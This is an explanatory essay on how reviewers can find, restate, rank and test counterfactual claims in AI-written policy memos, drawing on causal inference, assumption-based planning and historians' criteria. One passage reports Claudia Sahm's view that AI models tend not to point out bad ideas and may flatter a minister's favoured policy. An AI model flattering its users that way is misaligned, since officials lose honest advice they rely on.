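# Auditing counterfactual reasoning in AI-generated strategic and policy analysis

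## What a counterfactual claim is and why AI policy advice depends on it

A counterfactual claim is a statement about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. Policy advice is full of such claims, and most of them look like ordinary reports of fact. Suppose a ministry asks an AI system whether an old trade restriction worked, and the answer includes this: "The export ban delayed the rival programme by two years." The two years are the gap between when the programme reached its goal and when it would have done so without the ban. The date of the ban is on record, and the date the programme reached its goal may be too, but nobody could observe when it would have reached its goal without the ban.

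No future event can settle the claim about the delay, because nobody can observe how long the programme would have taken without the ban. A prediction that the programme would finish by 2030 could be checked in 2030. New evidence, such as a newly opened archive or a defecting engineer's account, can only make the claim about the delay more or less believable. An AI system can therefore get such a claim wrong, or slant it, without being contradicted by events.

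Written out in full, the sentence becomes: if the exporting state had not imposed the ban, the rival programme would have finished two years sooner. The "if" clause is the antecedent, the imagined change. The rest is the consequent, the outcome that supposedly follows from it. (Machine-learning researchers also speak of "counterfactual explanations", which are a different subject: they describe what change in the input would have altered a model's own decision, such as the extra income that would have turned a refused loan into an approved one.)

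Advice usually leaves out the baseline, the alternative course of events with which the analyst compares the actual one. "No ban" could mean free trade, a licensing system that would have stopped the most sensitive parts anyway, or the same ban a year later. The ban may have delayed the rival by two years compared with free trade, but by perhaps two months compared with strict licensing. Both figures could be right, so a person can't check a figure without knowing its baseline.

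US regulators' official default is a "no-action" baseline. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) found that both the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House guidance on regulatory analysis, and a proposed revision encourage agencies to use it. The agency forecasts what the world would look like without the rule, allowing for changes in markets, other regulations and compliance. For example, a rival programme might have run out of money even without a ban. The White House adopted a revision in November 2023 but dropped it in February 2025, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, so the 2003 text is back in force.

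### The missing outcome

Statisticians describe the difficulty using potential outcomes, which are the outcomes one case would have under each possible choice. We only ever observe one of them. Y(1) is the number of years a programme takes with a ban, and Y(0) is the number of years the same programme takes without one. The effect of the ban on that programme is Y(1) − Y(0). The table gives invented figures for four programmes.

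| Programme | Ban? | Y(1): years with a ban | Y(0): years without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 9 | missing |
| B | Yes | 11 | missing |
| C | No | missing | 6 |
| D | No | missing | 8 |

Every row has an empty cell, so the subtraction can't be done for any row. Claiming that the ban delayed programme A by two years amounts to writing 7 in A's empty cell. The table is consistent with 7, but also with 9, which would mean that the ban had no effect, and with 10, which would mean that it sped the programme up, perhaps by pushing the rival to build its own supply of parts.

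We can try to get around the gaps by comparing the column averages, which are 10 years with a ban and 7 without. The three-year difference is the delay caused by the ban only if A and B would have taken as long on average without a ban as C and D did. Suppose exporting states mostly ban sales to countries with weak domestic industry, because a ban has the most effect there. Weak industry also slows a programme by itself. It is then a confounder, a factor that influences both the policy and the outcome and so makes them move together even if neither causes the other. A and B might have taken the same 9 and 11 years without a ban, in which case the ban had no effect but the comparison would still show a three-year difference.

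Methods for estimating effects give analysts a way to justify estimates of outcomes they cannot observe. A randomised trial makes two groups alike except for chance differences, so analysts can use one group's average outcome to estimate what the other's would have been under the same treatment. For a single decision, an analyst can sometimes compute the unobserved outcome from a structural model, a set of equations for how causes produce each variable, provided the equations are right.

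Official language can hide the difference between observed results and assumptions about what would have happened. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluating policy, uses "counterfactual" for the observed outcomes of a control group that did not receive the policy. The glossary in the *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* is more exact and calls the unaffected group a proxy for what would have happened without the policy. Using the control group's results this way assumes that they are a good substitute for the missing outcome, and this is usually the assumption a critic should challenge.

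### Three questions that advice runs together

Take three sentences that could sit side by side in one memo:

- Programmes under export bans take longer than other programmes.
- An export ban on this country would slow its programme.
- Without the ban, this programme would have finished two years sooner.

The first sentence is about what tends to accompany a policy, and we can check it with good enough records, without assuming anything about causes. The next is about what a policy would do if a government adopted it, and records alone are not enough to check that because of confounders. The UK government makes the same point about AI tools, saying that even sophisticated techniques cannot establish causality from associations alone.

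The last sentence is about what would have happened in this one case. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey of research on causal reasoning by language models, distinguishes predicting an effect ("What if I do...?") from revisiting a past decision ("What if I had done...?"). A solid answer to the first question does not by itself answer the second. Imagine a large randomised trial of export bans in which bans delayed programmes by two years on average. The average would be the same whether every ban caused a two-year delay or half of them caused a four-year delay and the rest caused none. Programme A could belong to either half, and repeating the trial would only give the same average again.

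The claim about the single past case is the hardest of the three to check. A government can test a policy by trying it in some places and not in others and comparing the results, but a past case is over and had only one outcome. Where no control group exists, the UK government points evaluators to methods that trace the causal chain within the case, but warns that these do not give a precise estimate of the size of an effect. A claim that a ban slowed a programme might hold up under these methods, but a claim that it did so by two years needs further evidence. An AI system can produce that figure just as readily without such evidence.

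Some evidence suggests that language models lean towards causal readings. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2023 evaluation in which GPT models tended to find causal relations between events where none existed. One possible explanation is that writers flag causes with words such as "lead to" but seldom record that two events were unrelated. Those models are long out of date and newer ones may do better, though they too learn from text with that imbalance.

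"Lessons learned" rest on the hardest kind of claim, because a policy was a mistake only if some available alternative would have done better. The UK government gives learning as one of its two main reasons for evaluating policy, and adds that even abandoned policies can teach officials which mistakes to avoid.

In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) describes a case whose lesson looks easy to draw. In 2014 the UK's Ministry of Justice launched Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform that split the probation service and handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies paid by results. Reoffending data took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute a change in it to any one company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did committed 22% more offences each. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

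Gilbert calls the failure predictable and may well be right, particularly about the contracts, which paid for a result that nobody could properly measure. The effect on crime is less clear. The 22% rise compares one period with another, but the lesson depends on how much reoffending there would have been if the probation service had not been split up. If policing changed over the same years, some of the rise would have happened anyway. If reoffending was about to fall without the reform, the reform did more damage than the 22% suggests. A ministry that uses the "lessons learned" paper ten years later to plan the contracting out of another service will be relying on the paper's assumption about what would have happened without the reform.

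### How far AI systems already do this work

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama. In October 2026 he said that if he ran the council today and had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, reported the remark on the day Furman launched Econvitals, a site of economic data and analysis that he had built in his spare time, mostly with Claude. Furman also showed sample economics papers that AI had written entirely from short prompts. He would still leave meetings, the press and Congress to people. A week later Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, went further and wrote that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of about 35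 did in his time.

Furman described the reaction as "generally negative". *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collected some of the responses. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Biden, argued that the work is tailored to each situation and depends on sensing how the people in the room are reacting. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, listed what Furman's junior staff had gone on to do and asked, in effect, where the next generation would come from. Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the US health department, had built AI tools at two federal offices and found that faster and better research raised demand for it, so the offices needed more economists.

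Little of this contradicts the view that the systems can do the analysis. The reply most relevant to counterfactual claims came in a later column by Sahm, summarised in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Sahm wrote that people point out bad ideas and AI models tend not to. Her example was a memo that the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote for the council in the 1960s against a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. She was drawing on experience of colleagues who said no, and she offered no measurement of how often models fail to do so. If she is right, though, a model asked to assess a minister's favourite policy will be slow to suggest that the country would have done as well without it.

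British departments have been more cautious. The innovation foundation Nesta has piloted Policy Atlas, an AI tool that finds and summarises evidence on policies from around the world, in the Cabinet Office (10 users) and the Department of Health and Social Care (40 users). *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that users mainly valued the tool's speed. Those users want to know, among other things, what outcomes a foreign policy achieved and whether the conditions that made it work exist in Britain, and both are causal questions.

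The way a model processes evidence also affects how that evidence is presented. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a test by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at Cambridge, who ran 63 United Nations documents through several methods. One automated pipeline returned 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine using criteria they wrote themselves. An official who saw only the nine themes would not know how much they depended on those criteria.

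US agencies have used AI for years to sort public comments on proposed rules, Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania told a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. Agencies have since moved on to drafting. The Treasury now reports a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

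In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini. The department already had an unpublished AI draft of one aviation rule. Its general counsel expected a draft in no more than 20 minutes and wanted rules that were "good enough". An official presenting the plan estimated Gemini's share of the writing at 80% to 90% and called most of what goes into the preambles "word salad". An agency uses the preamble to explain its reasons for a rule, including what it thinks would happen without the rule.

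### What the reviewer is up against

The reviewer is the person or team who must decide whether to rely on an AI system's counterfactual claims. A fact-checking agent can compare a stated unemployment rate for last March with the published figure. But no published figure shows what the rate would have been if Congress had rejected a stimulus bill, so the agent can confirm every number around that claim without testing the claim itself. Furman told Irwin that with fact-checking agents the output is "completely reliable", and that worries about hallucination are out of date or come from incompetent use. Even if that is true of facts, it doesn't follow for counterfactual claims.

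Fluent writing makes this worse, because a reviewer can check only the reasoning behind a counterfactual claim, and that reasoning will read well whether or not it is sound. The UK government warns evaluators that AI tools can produce plausible but false analysis, and advises them to verify all of the output or at least a representative sample. Zhao and colleagues note that advanced models score very well on a widely used test of counterfactual reasoning, but each item typically gives one premise and asks what would have happened if it had been false. Those scores offer little reassurance about a model's analysis of an export ban, which involves many interacting events, some of them unrecorded.

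Sometimes the reviewer will not know that a model did the reasoning. The legal scholar Bridget Dooling argues that US agencies do not acknowledge AI use in specific rulemakings and that AI-generated text can pass undetected (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026).

The volume of papers is also a problem. "Any idiot could write 300 papers a year now," Furman told Irwin, and the papers would be factually correct. If a thorough re-analysis of one paper takes a week, an optimistic estimate, a single author at that rate would keep six reviewers busy all year. One research officer in the health department's pilot told Policy Atlas and Kanders that the tool had saved a great deal of time in finding evidence, but that understanding and weighing it took as long as before.

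## Finding the counterfactual claims and ranking them by what depends on them

A reviewer with limited time needs to list the counterfactual claims in a memo and decide what order to check them in. Few of these claims begin with "if", which makes them harder to find.

People in Washington often say that US engagement with China failed. Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, finds three claims in that statement. Two are about what happened: that engagement did not commit China to a US-led international order, and that it did not liberalise Chinese politics, although it aimed to do both. The third, which Johnston calls "mostly unspoken", is the counterfactual claim that the United States would be better off today without engagement, because it would have prepared earlier to compete with China or contain it.

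Evidence about what happened under engagement can't show what would have happened under another policy, which might have been worse. Johnston describes one possible alternative, in which a hostile and heavily armed China is shut out of world markets and helps North Korea and Iran towards nuclear weapons. His own defence of engagement has the same problem. He argues that engagement coincided with more Chinese support for international rules in five of the six areas where President Clinton said in 1997 that he expected progress, but China might have moved that way without it.

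### Claims in ordinary words

The memo below is invented. Bold type marks the words that bring in a counterfactual.

> The 2019 export ban **delayed** the rival's prototype by two years. The licensing system before it had **failed**, and keeping that system so long **lost** our manufacturers their lead. Port inspections **prevented** large-scale smuggling. **Thanks to** the agreement with allied suppliers, the rival could not buy the parts elsewhere. The years before the ban were a **missed opportunity**. Fourteen months after the ban, the rival opened its own parts factory. If the ministry lifts the ban, imports will resume within weeks. We recommend extending the ban for five years, to slow the production model, and renewing the allied agreement.

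| Words | What the author implies |
|---|---|
| delayed | Without the ban, the prototype would have been ready two years sooner. |
| failed | Some other system would have kept more parts out of the rival's hands. |
| cost | If the ministry had replaced licensing earlier, the manufacturers would still lead. |
| prevented | Without inspections, smugglers would have moved large quantities. |
| thanks to | Without the agreement, the rival would have bought the parts elsewhere. |
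| missed opportunity | Something better would have followed from some other choice. |

The sentence about the parts factory has no such marker, but most readers will take it to mean that the ban pushed the rival into making its own parts. That is a counterfactual claim too, and it counts against the ban. The sentence that begins with "if" is a prediction, which the ministry could check by lifting the ban.

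Searching for telltale words will therefore miss some claims and turn up sentences that don't belong on the list. Automated detection has the same problem. Yang, Obadinma and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 5*, set a public challenge in which programs had to recognise counterfactual sentences and extract the antecedent and consequent. Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Topic-Aware Causal Intervention for Counterfactual Detection*, report that earlier detectors relied on clue phrases and did much worse without them.

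Searching for causal claims in general finds more counterfactuals, since anyone who credits a policy with an effect implies that things would have gone differently without it. In *Identifying attributions of causality in political text*, García-Corral (2025) points out that even a verb like "increased" can mean "caused to be higher". García-Corral trained a small language model on news headlines about two wars, and it identified about 86% of the causal headlines in a validation set. But a headline counted as causal only if it stated both the cause and the effect, so "a missed opportunity" would not have qualified. The method also doesn't separate true claims from false ones, so someone still has to check what it finds.

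People miss claims as well. In *ClimateCause*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) studied 75 statements from a report by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and found causal claims in 63, with about 14 cause-and-effect pairs in each. In a first round, two trained annotators separately annotated 11 statements. They agreed completely on which statements were causal, but their agreement on which words signalled the cause was slightly worse than chance. Often only one of them noticed an implicit claim, and the other usually accepted it after an explanation.

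Eleven statements is a small sample, and unfamiliar abbreviations caused some of the trouble. Still, most of the differences were oversights, which suggests that two reviewers should read a memo separately and keep every claim that either of them finds. A language model can add a third list, though it will probably include many false entries. Allein and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, since superseded, to pick out the events in each statement that belonged to a causal chain. It found about four-fifths of them, but two-thirds of its picks were wrong. That many false entries is tolerable in a first pass, because reviewers can strike them out more easily than they can notice missing claims.

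### Restating a claim

Before checking a claim, the reviewer has to restate it precisely enough that it could be wrong. The vaguest part is often the antecedent. Many critics say that the United States made a mistake in backing China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. Steinberg (2020), in *What Went Wrong?*, a former US deputy secretary of state, separates three things that Washington could have done instead:

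- **Deny China permanent normal trade status** while letting it join. Steinberg thinks this would mainly have hurt US exporters, because their foreign competitors would have had better access to China.
- **Block China's entry.** This needed the support of allies such as Japan and Germany, which wanted the Chinese market, and it would mostly have prolonged the trade relations that already existed.
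- **Hold out for a better deal.** Steinberg finds it almost certain that China would have conceded something more, but he doubts that the concessions would have saved many US factory jobs.

An objection to one of these may not apply to the others, so an author who writes only "mistake" can switch from one to another when challenged. Steinberg is equally careful about the outcome. Before arguing his case, he defines a "better" relationship as one with more cooperation and less risk of conflict, and he sets the period at 30 years.

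The table breaks this into nine questions, with answers for two claims. The details of the export ban are invented, as are the job figure, dates of effect and probability in the WTO column.

| Question | "The export ban delayed the rival's prototype by two years" | "Backing China's WTO entry was a mistake" |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts differently? | The cabinet | US trade negotiators |
| What exactly changes? | It rejects the ban | They refuse the terms on offer and demand stronger safeguards against broken commitments |
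| When? | March 2019 | November 1999 |
| By what plausible route? | One wavering minister votes the other way | Washington backs away, as it did in April 1999, and China again returns to the table |
| What stays fixed? | The rival's budget and the allies' export rules | China's leadership and the pace of factory automation |
| Which outcome? | A working prototype | At least 200,000 more US manufacturing jobs |
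| By what date? | End of 2023 (actual date: end of 2025) | End of 2010 |
| Compared with which baseline? | The 2018 licensing rules continue | China joins in 2003 on the stricter terms |
| With what probability? | 70% | 40% |

Written out in full, the claim about the ban is that if one minister had voted the other way in March 2019 and the 2018 licensing rules had continued, with the rival's budget and the allies' rules unchanged, there is a 70% probability that the rival would have had a working prototype by the end of 2023 instead of 2025. People can now dispute specific parts of the claim. A specialist might accept everything except the assumption that the budget would have stayed the same, arguing that the rival raised it because of the ban.

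The restated WTO claim looks much weaker than the original because, at 40%, its author thinks the extra jobs would probably not have appeared. "Would have" can mean a probability of 55% or 95%, and readers tend to assume the higher figure.

Scholars also judge counterfactual history partly by this kind of clarity. When a claim comes from data, specifying the outcome, date and baseline defines much of the estimand, the exact causal quantity that analysts set out to measure.

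The reviewer should fill in what the memo contains, then ask the AI system that wrote it the remaining questions and mark those answers as late additions. A model will readily produce a baseline when asked, even if the original analysis didn't use one. If it gives a different baseline each time, the original analysis probably didn't use one.

"The years before the ban were a missed opportunity" can't be restated as a specific counterfactual because the memo gives no actor, action, date or outcome. The missed opportunity could be an earlier ban or friendly talks with the rival, which are nearly opposite policies, and evidence against one reading wouldn't count against the other. A reviewer who picked one would be auditing their own claim rather than the memo's. The claim should therefore be entered as "cannot be audited", and the recommendations have to be justified without it.

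### Would the advice change?

RAND, the US research institute, developed a test for ranking assumptions while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) defined an assumption as important if negating it would significantly change an organisation's plans. They deliberately left its truth out of the definition. For instance, the Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces. It had spent a lot of money preparing for that, but its operations would stay the same if it fought alone, so the assumption was not important in this sense. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the whole concept depended on it.

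Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the Army's concept, eight of them unstated. Of the nine examples they published, they thought only the unstated ones arguably passed the test. It therefore makes sense to finish looking for hidden claims before ranking any. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls important assumptions "load-bearing" and recommends showing the list to an outsider with a note saying the planners could think of no others. Outsiders then often add an assumption that seems obvious to them.

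The reviewer can apply the test to the invented memo by assuming each claim is false in turn and rereading the recommendations. If the ban did not delay the prototype, there is little reason to extend it. If the rival could not have bought the parts elsewhere anyway, the ban can continue but the ministry does not need to renew the allied agreement. If the manufacturers would have lost their lead under any system, neither recommendation changes, so the reviewer can check the claim about the manufacturers last, however doubtful it looks.

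The size of an effect needs the same treatment. Suppose the author claims that the ban delayed the rival by two years, and the ministry considers the ban worthwhile if the delay is at least one year. The advice still holds if the true delay was half what the author claims, so the reviewer should test "at least one year", which is easier to defend than "two years".

Testing claims one at a time can mislead when either of two claims would be enough to support the advice. Assuming that one is false doesn't change the advice, so both rank near the bottom of the list, even though the advice would lose its support if both were false. That could easily happen if both came from the same doubtful source. Auditors should therefore also test claims as a group when they share a source or a method.

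If the list is still too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest a stricter test for what counts as a significant change. They also want the organisation's leaders to make or approve the cuts, since dropping an assumption narrows the choices they see. For an AI-written memo, that role falls to the official who will act on it.

### Putting numbers on dependence

Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock ran a pilot that tried to measure this kind of dependence, reported in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (2021). They asked how much a different past would change what analysts believe about China now and what they expect from it.

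They interviewed 15 experts on US–China relations and read the work of many more. They sorted the views into four schools of thought by how aggressive each considers China's intentions and how strong it considers China's capabilities. They summarised each school in an 800-word essay, cut that to 80 words, and turned the opinions into probabilities. For the school most worried on both counts, for example, they put the probability that China is "more aggressive" at 80%.

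Next they estimated how likely each school would consider five futures:

- China lashes out militarily within ten years.
- China gains a very large technological lead over the United States.
- China's military strength equals that of the United States.
- China runs into unexpected economic problems.
- The two countries cooperate to their mutual benefit.

There were five forecasts for each of the four schools, or 20 probabilities in total. The probabilities for military parity ranged from 10% for the least worried school to 70% for the most worried.

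Scoblic and colleagues then considered four alternative histories that had come up in the interviews. In the first, the United States pressed Taiwan more consistently to prepare its defences. In the second, it took a harder line in the 2012 standoff between China and the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal. In the third, it stayed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact it left in 2017. In the fourth, it never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. For each history, they revised every school's view of China's intentions and capabilities and recalculated the 20 forecasts, producing 80 new probabilities.

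The counterfactuals barely changed the forecasts. Among those most worried about China, the estimated probability of Chinese military action fell from 39% to 32% with a better-defended Taiwan. Without the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan fell by 3 points. Almost every change was within the original forecasts' margin of error, and none made a likely event unlikely.

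The calculation used a Bayesian net, a set of linked probabilities in which a change in one belief carries through to the others. A simplified version with a single link shows how a large change can shrink on the way. Suppose the most worried school puts the chance of military action at 46% if China is aggressive and 11% if it is not (both figures are invented). With an 80% probability that China is aggressive, the forecast is

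0.80 × 46% + 0.20 × 11% = 39%.

If a better-defended Taiwan lowered that 80% to 60%, the forecast would be

0.60 × 46% + 0.40 × 11% = 32%.

A 20-point change in the probability that China's intentions are aggressive moves the forecast chance of military action by only 7 points, because that chance differs by 35 points between an aggressive China and a peaceful one.

Scoblic and colleagues treat a change of 7 percentage points as small, but it could be very large for a decision about Taiwan's defences. If a government would pay for stronger defences to cut the risk of war by 2 points, a 7-point cut is more than enough to justify them. So the reviewer has to compare the size of a shift with the size that would change the advice.

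Scoblic and colleagues list several objections to their pilot. The most serious is that they estimated the experts' probabilities themselves, both the original figures and the revised ones. They concede that they may have misread people, since words such as "likely" mean different things to different writers, and they propose working more closely with the experts and using larger panels of readers. The 39% and 32% figures therefore describe the researchers' picture of a worried expert, and their finding that all four schools would react weakly may reflect how they chose the numbers.

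Another objection is that putting probabilities on qualitative opinions, or forcing overlapping views into four categories, is meaningless. The authors reply that rough odds are still useful to policymakers, citing tournaments in which the best forecasters gave well-calibrated probabilities. But those forecasters were giving their own views about events that later happened or didn't, so their success doesn't show that anyone can infer a probability from another person's essay.

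Critics could also say that the pilot tested the wrong events. It left out China's WTO entry, the 1996 standoff in the Taiwan Strait, the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and President Trump's trade war. The authors agree that more events need testing, but ask why experts argued over the chosen four if those events obviously made no difference. The debate over the trade pact is easy to explain, because people also cared about its effect on American trade, which none of the five forecasts covers.

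Finally, the experts might reject the results because their own beliefs are inconsistent. In that case, the authors suspect that the model may be more accurate, since simple statistical models have often outperformed experts. They lean towards concluding that many famous turning points in US–China relations changed little.

Even with perfect numbers, the method would measure only how much a claim matters to a belief, not whether it is true. The authors call this a "silver" standard because there is no gold standard for what would really have happened. Someone who wrongly thinks that a stronger Taiwan would have ended all danger of war will show an enormous shift, and a true claim may produce none.

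A later study had forecasters supply their own probabilities. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, with Tetlock again among them, asked eight skilled forecasters how 75 possible developments would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Eight is a small group, and they had to answer quickly about remote events. The scoring method is useful all the same, because it combines the size of a change with its likelihood. For a claim c and a conclusion U, the "value of information" is

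VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U)),

where KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how far a revised probability p is from the original q.

Suppose a reviewer gives a recommendation a 60% chance of being right. The reviewer is 98% sure that the claim about the ban is true, but if it were false, the recommendation's chance of being right would fall to 10%. The reviewer gives the claim about the allied agreement a 50% chance of being true. The recommendation would have an 80% chance of being right if that claim were true and a 40% chance if it were false. The agreement claim scores 0.086 and the ban claim only 0.011, although the recommendation depends far more on the ban claim.

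That ranking is sensible if the reviewer's 98% confidence is well founded. If the reviewer is confident because the memo is fluent, the score moves the most important claim down the list before anyone has checked it. It is safer to rank by dependence alone, record doubt in a separate column and use it only to break ties. Dewar and colleagues expected the worst disruption from judgements that an organisation had come to treat as facts, and a score that rises with doubt would put those judgements at the bottom.

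## Applying the historians' tests

After ranking the claims, the reviewer can start testing the most important one. Many of the tests for claims about a single past case come from historians and political scientists, although some historians deny that anyone can test such claims.

### The dispute over might-have-beens

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in 1905 that historians need counterfactuals to judge causes. One of his examples was the Battle of Marathon in 490 BC, where the Athenians defeated a Persian invasion. Whether that victory helped cause the later achievements of Greek thought depends on what would have followed a defeat. Weber thought the Persians would probably have imposed a religious regime, so the victory made those achievements more likely and counts as one of their causes. A historian can support this judgement with evidence of what the Persians did in regions they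 conquered and what Greece was like at the time.

Many historians objected to counterfactual reasoning. M. M. Postan wrote that "the might-have-beens of history are not a profitable subject of discussion", and A. J. P. Taylor told historians never to speculate about what did not happen. Fearon quotes both in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991). E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as "parlour games". According to Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Carr complained that writers pick their turning points arbitrarily, guess at what follows and reach whatever conclusion suits them.

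Richard J. Evans, a historian of Nazi Germany, renewed the attack on counterfactual history in *Altered Pasts* (2013). He wrote that most writers of it are conservatives and accused them of wishful thinking. He also said that historians prefer to find enough causes for an event that it would still have happened without any one of them.

But "would still have happened without" is a strong counterfactual claim. Niall Ferguson, who edited one of the books that Evans criticised, shows that Evans makes others. In Elman, Ferguson and Mueller (2017), *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"*, Ferguson quotes Evans's history of the Nazis' rise, which says that things might have gone differently "at almost every turn". The charge of wishful thinking is harder to answer, but it is a reason to test counterfactuals rather than renounce them, since historians who renounce them still use them.

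Fearon's argument is statistical. Someone who explains one event by one suspected cause has one case and one variable. Fearon defines degrees of freedom as the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one, which here gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With negative degrees of freedom, the analyst can't draw a causal conclusion without adding cases, either imaginary ones in which the cause is absent or real ones that resemble the original.

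Comparisons of real cases also rely on counterfactuals. An analyst who compares countries with and without export bans has to rule out confounders. Fearon shows that this requires believing that if the countries had chosen differently, the other influences on the outcome would not have differed systematically. He doesn't firmly settle whether counterfactual argument is a good method. He asks only that scholars who rely on it do so openly and make their arguments as defensible as they can.

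### Clarity and cotenability

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Tetlock and Belkin proposed six criteria that later writers have mostly adapted. Tetlock also worked on the US–China pilot described above.

| Criterion | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| Clarity | What exactly changes, and which outcome is supposed to change with it? |
| Cotenability | Can the imagined change, the facts kept fixed and the reasoning all hold together? |
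| Minimal rewrite | How much known history has to change to bring the antecedent about? |
| Theoretical consistency | What general principle leads from the change to the outcome, and do specialists accept it? |
| Statistical consistency | What usually happened in comparable cases? |
| Projectability | What else should we find if the principle is true, and do we find it? |

"Standing up to Hitler would have prevented the war" fails the clarity test because it doesn't say who would have stood up to him, when, or over what. The date matters because there may have been a point after which nobody could have deterred him. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow 2000) reports that historians have searched German documents for that point. A clear version would be "If Britain and France had threatened war over Czechoslovakia in September 1938, Germany would not have invaded any country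 by the end of 1939." Yuen Foong Khong has a chapter on confronting Hitler in Tetlock and Belkin's book.

It also needs to be clear how the change comes about. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) considers what its author would have had for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. If the children had eaten it all, the author would have had bread, but if nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. Similarly, a scenario with no export ban because one minister changed sides differs from one with no ban because the two countries had become friends.

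Levy points out that each added detail makes an imagined course of events less likely, and he recommends a moderate amount of detail.

Cotenability comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The standard example of a failure is the economic historian Robert Fogel's claim that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways. He assumed, among other things, that Americans would have developed the internal combustion engine and the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology to build cars would also have been able to build railways, so the assumption undermines the premise of an America without them.

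The argument can be repaired by supposing that something blocked railways without blocking the alternatives. Levy mentions in a footnote that laws, financial rules or political pressure might have done this. The premise "if the law had prohibited railways" is cotenable with early cars, because the prohibition explains why cars spread and railways did not. But it is harder to reconcile with minimal rewrite, because it requires explaining why Congress would have passed such a law.

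Virmajoki thinks that people can take cotenability too far. Suppose a colony of bacteria doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If there had been 8,000 instead of 4,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later, even though the colony couldn't have reached 8,000 by then under the growth rule. This counterfactual makes sense because we imagine someone adding bacteria from outside and the rule applying from then on. So a reviewer shouldn't reject an antecedent just because it was unlikely given how things normally work. Fogel's counterfactual is harder to defend because it requires the same theory of invention to apply to cars but not to railways.

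### Minimal rewrite

The minimal-rewrite rule tests only the antecedent, so a counterfactual can pass even if its consequent is doubtful. "If Al Gore had been president in 2003, the United States would not have invaded Iraq" passes easily, because a few disputed ballots in Florida would have been enough to make Gore president. But the political scientist Frank Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of US intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too.

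One example Levy gives of a counterfactual that fails is the claim that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been democratic. Whatever had made it democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the peace to democracy.

Some counterfactuals change less of history than others. Levy suggests that the best antecedents are events that were more likely beforehand than what actually happened. Archduke Franz Ferdinand's survival in June 1914 is a good example. A first attack that day had already failed, and the gunman, Gavrilo Princip, got his chance only because the procession took a wrong turn and the archduke's car stopped in front of him.

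Analysts who follow the rule may focus too much on accidents and individuals, because a different president or a missed shot is easier to imagine than a different economy. The historian Francis Gavin raised this worry in the debate that Elman and colleagues review. In a policy memo, an analyst might write a page on one minister's vote and not mention that the customs service had been too weak to enforce any rule. Virmajoki adds that a far-fetched antecedent can still identify a real cause, although it is hard to assess without similar cases for comparison.

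Ferguson's version of the rule is stricter. He allows only alternatives that people at the time considered and recorded in a source that has survived. This rule is useful for checking AI-written advice. A model asked what a cabinet should have done in 2019 might describe a licensing scheme that nobody thought of until 2022, and it would be unfair to blame the cabinet for not adopting it.

Lebow thinks the rule puts counterfactual history in a "straitjacket". It would exclude illness, accidents, weather and impulsive acts, as well as anyone who left no papers or was afraid to write things down. He also points out that Ferguson breaks the rule in *The Pity of War*. Ferguson argues there that a bigger German army might have averted the First World War, and relies on a 1913 expansion plan that the chancellor never seriously considered.

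Levy also finds the demand for written evidence too restrictive. Ferguson replies that the only other way to know what people contemplated is to guess, or "to hold a séance". Elman notes that the two are closer than they seem, since Ferguson accepts other forms of record and Levy mainly wants to include interviews. They differ more over options that nobody considered. Levy, following the historian Paul Schroeder, allows these if the analyst explains why people overlooked them. Imagining that a lost message arrived is a small change, but imagining that leaders chose an option they had ignored because they lacked the resources for it is a large one.

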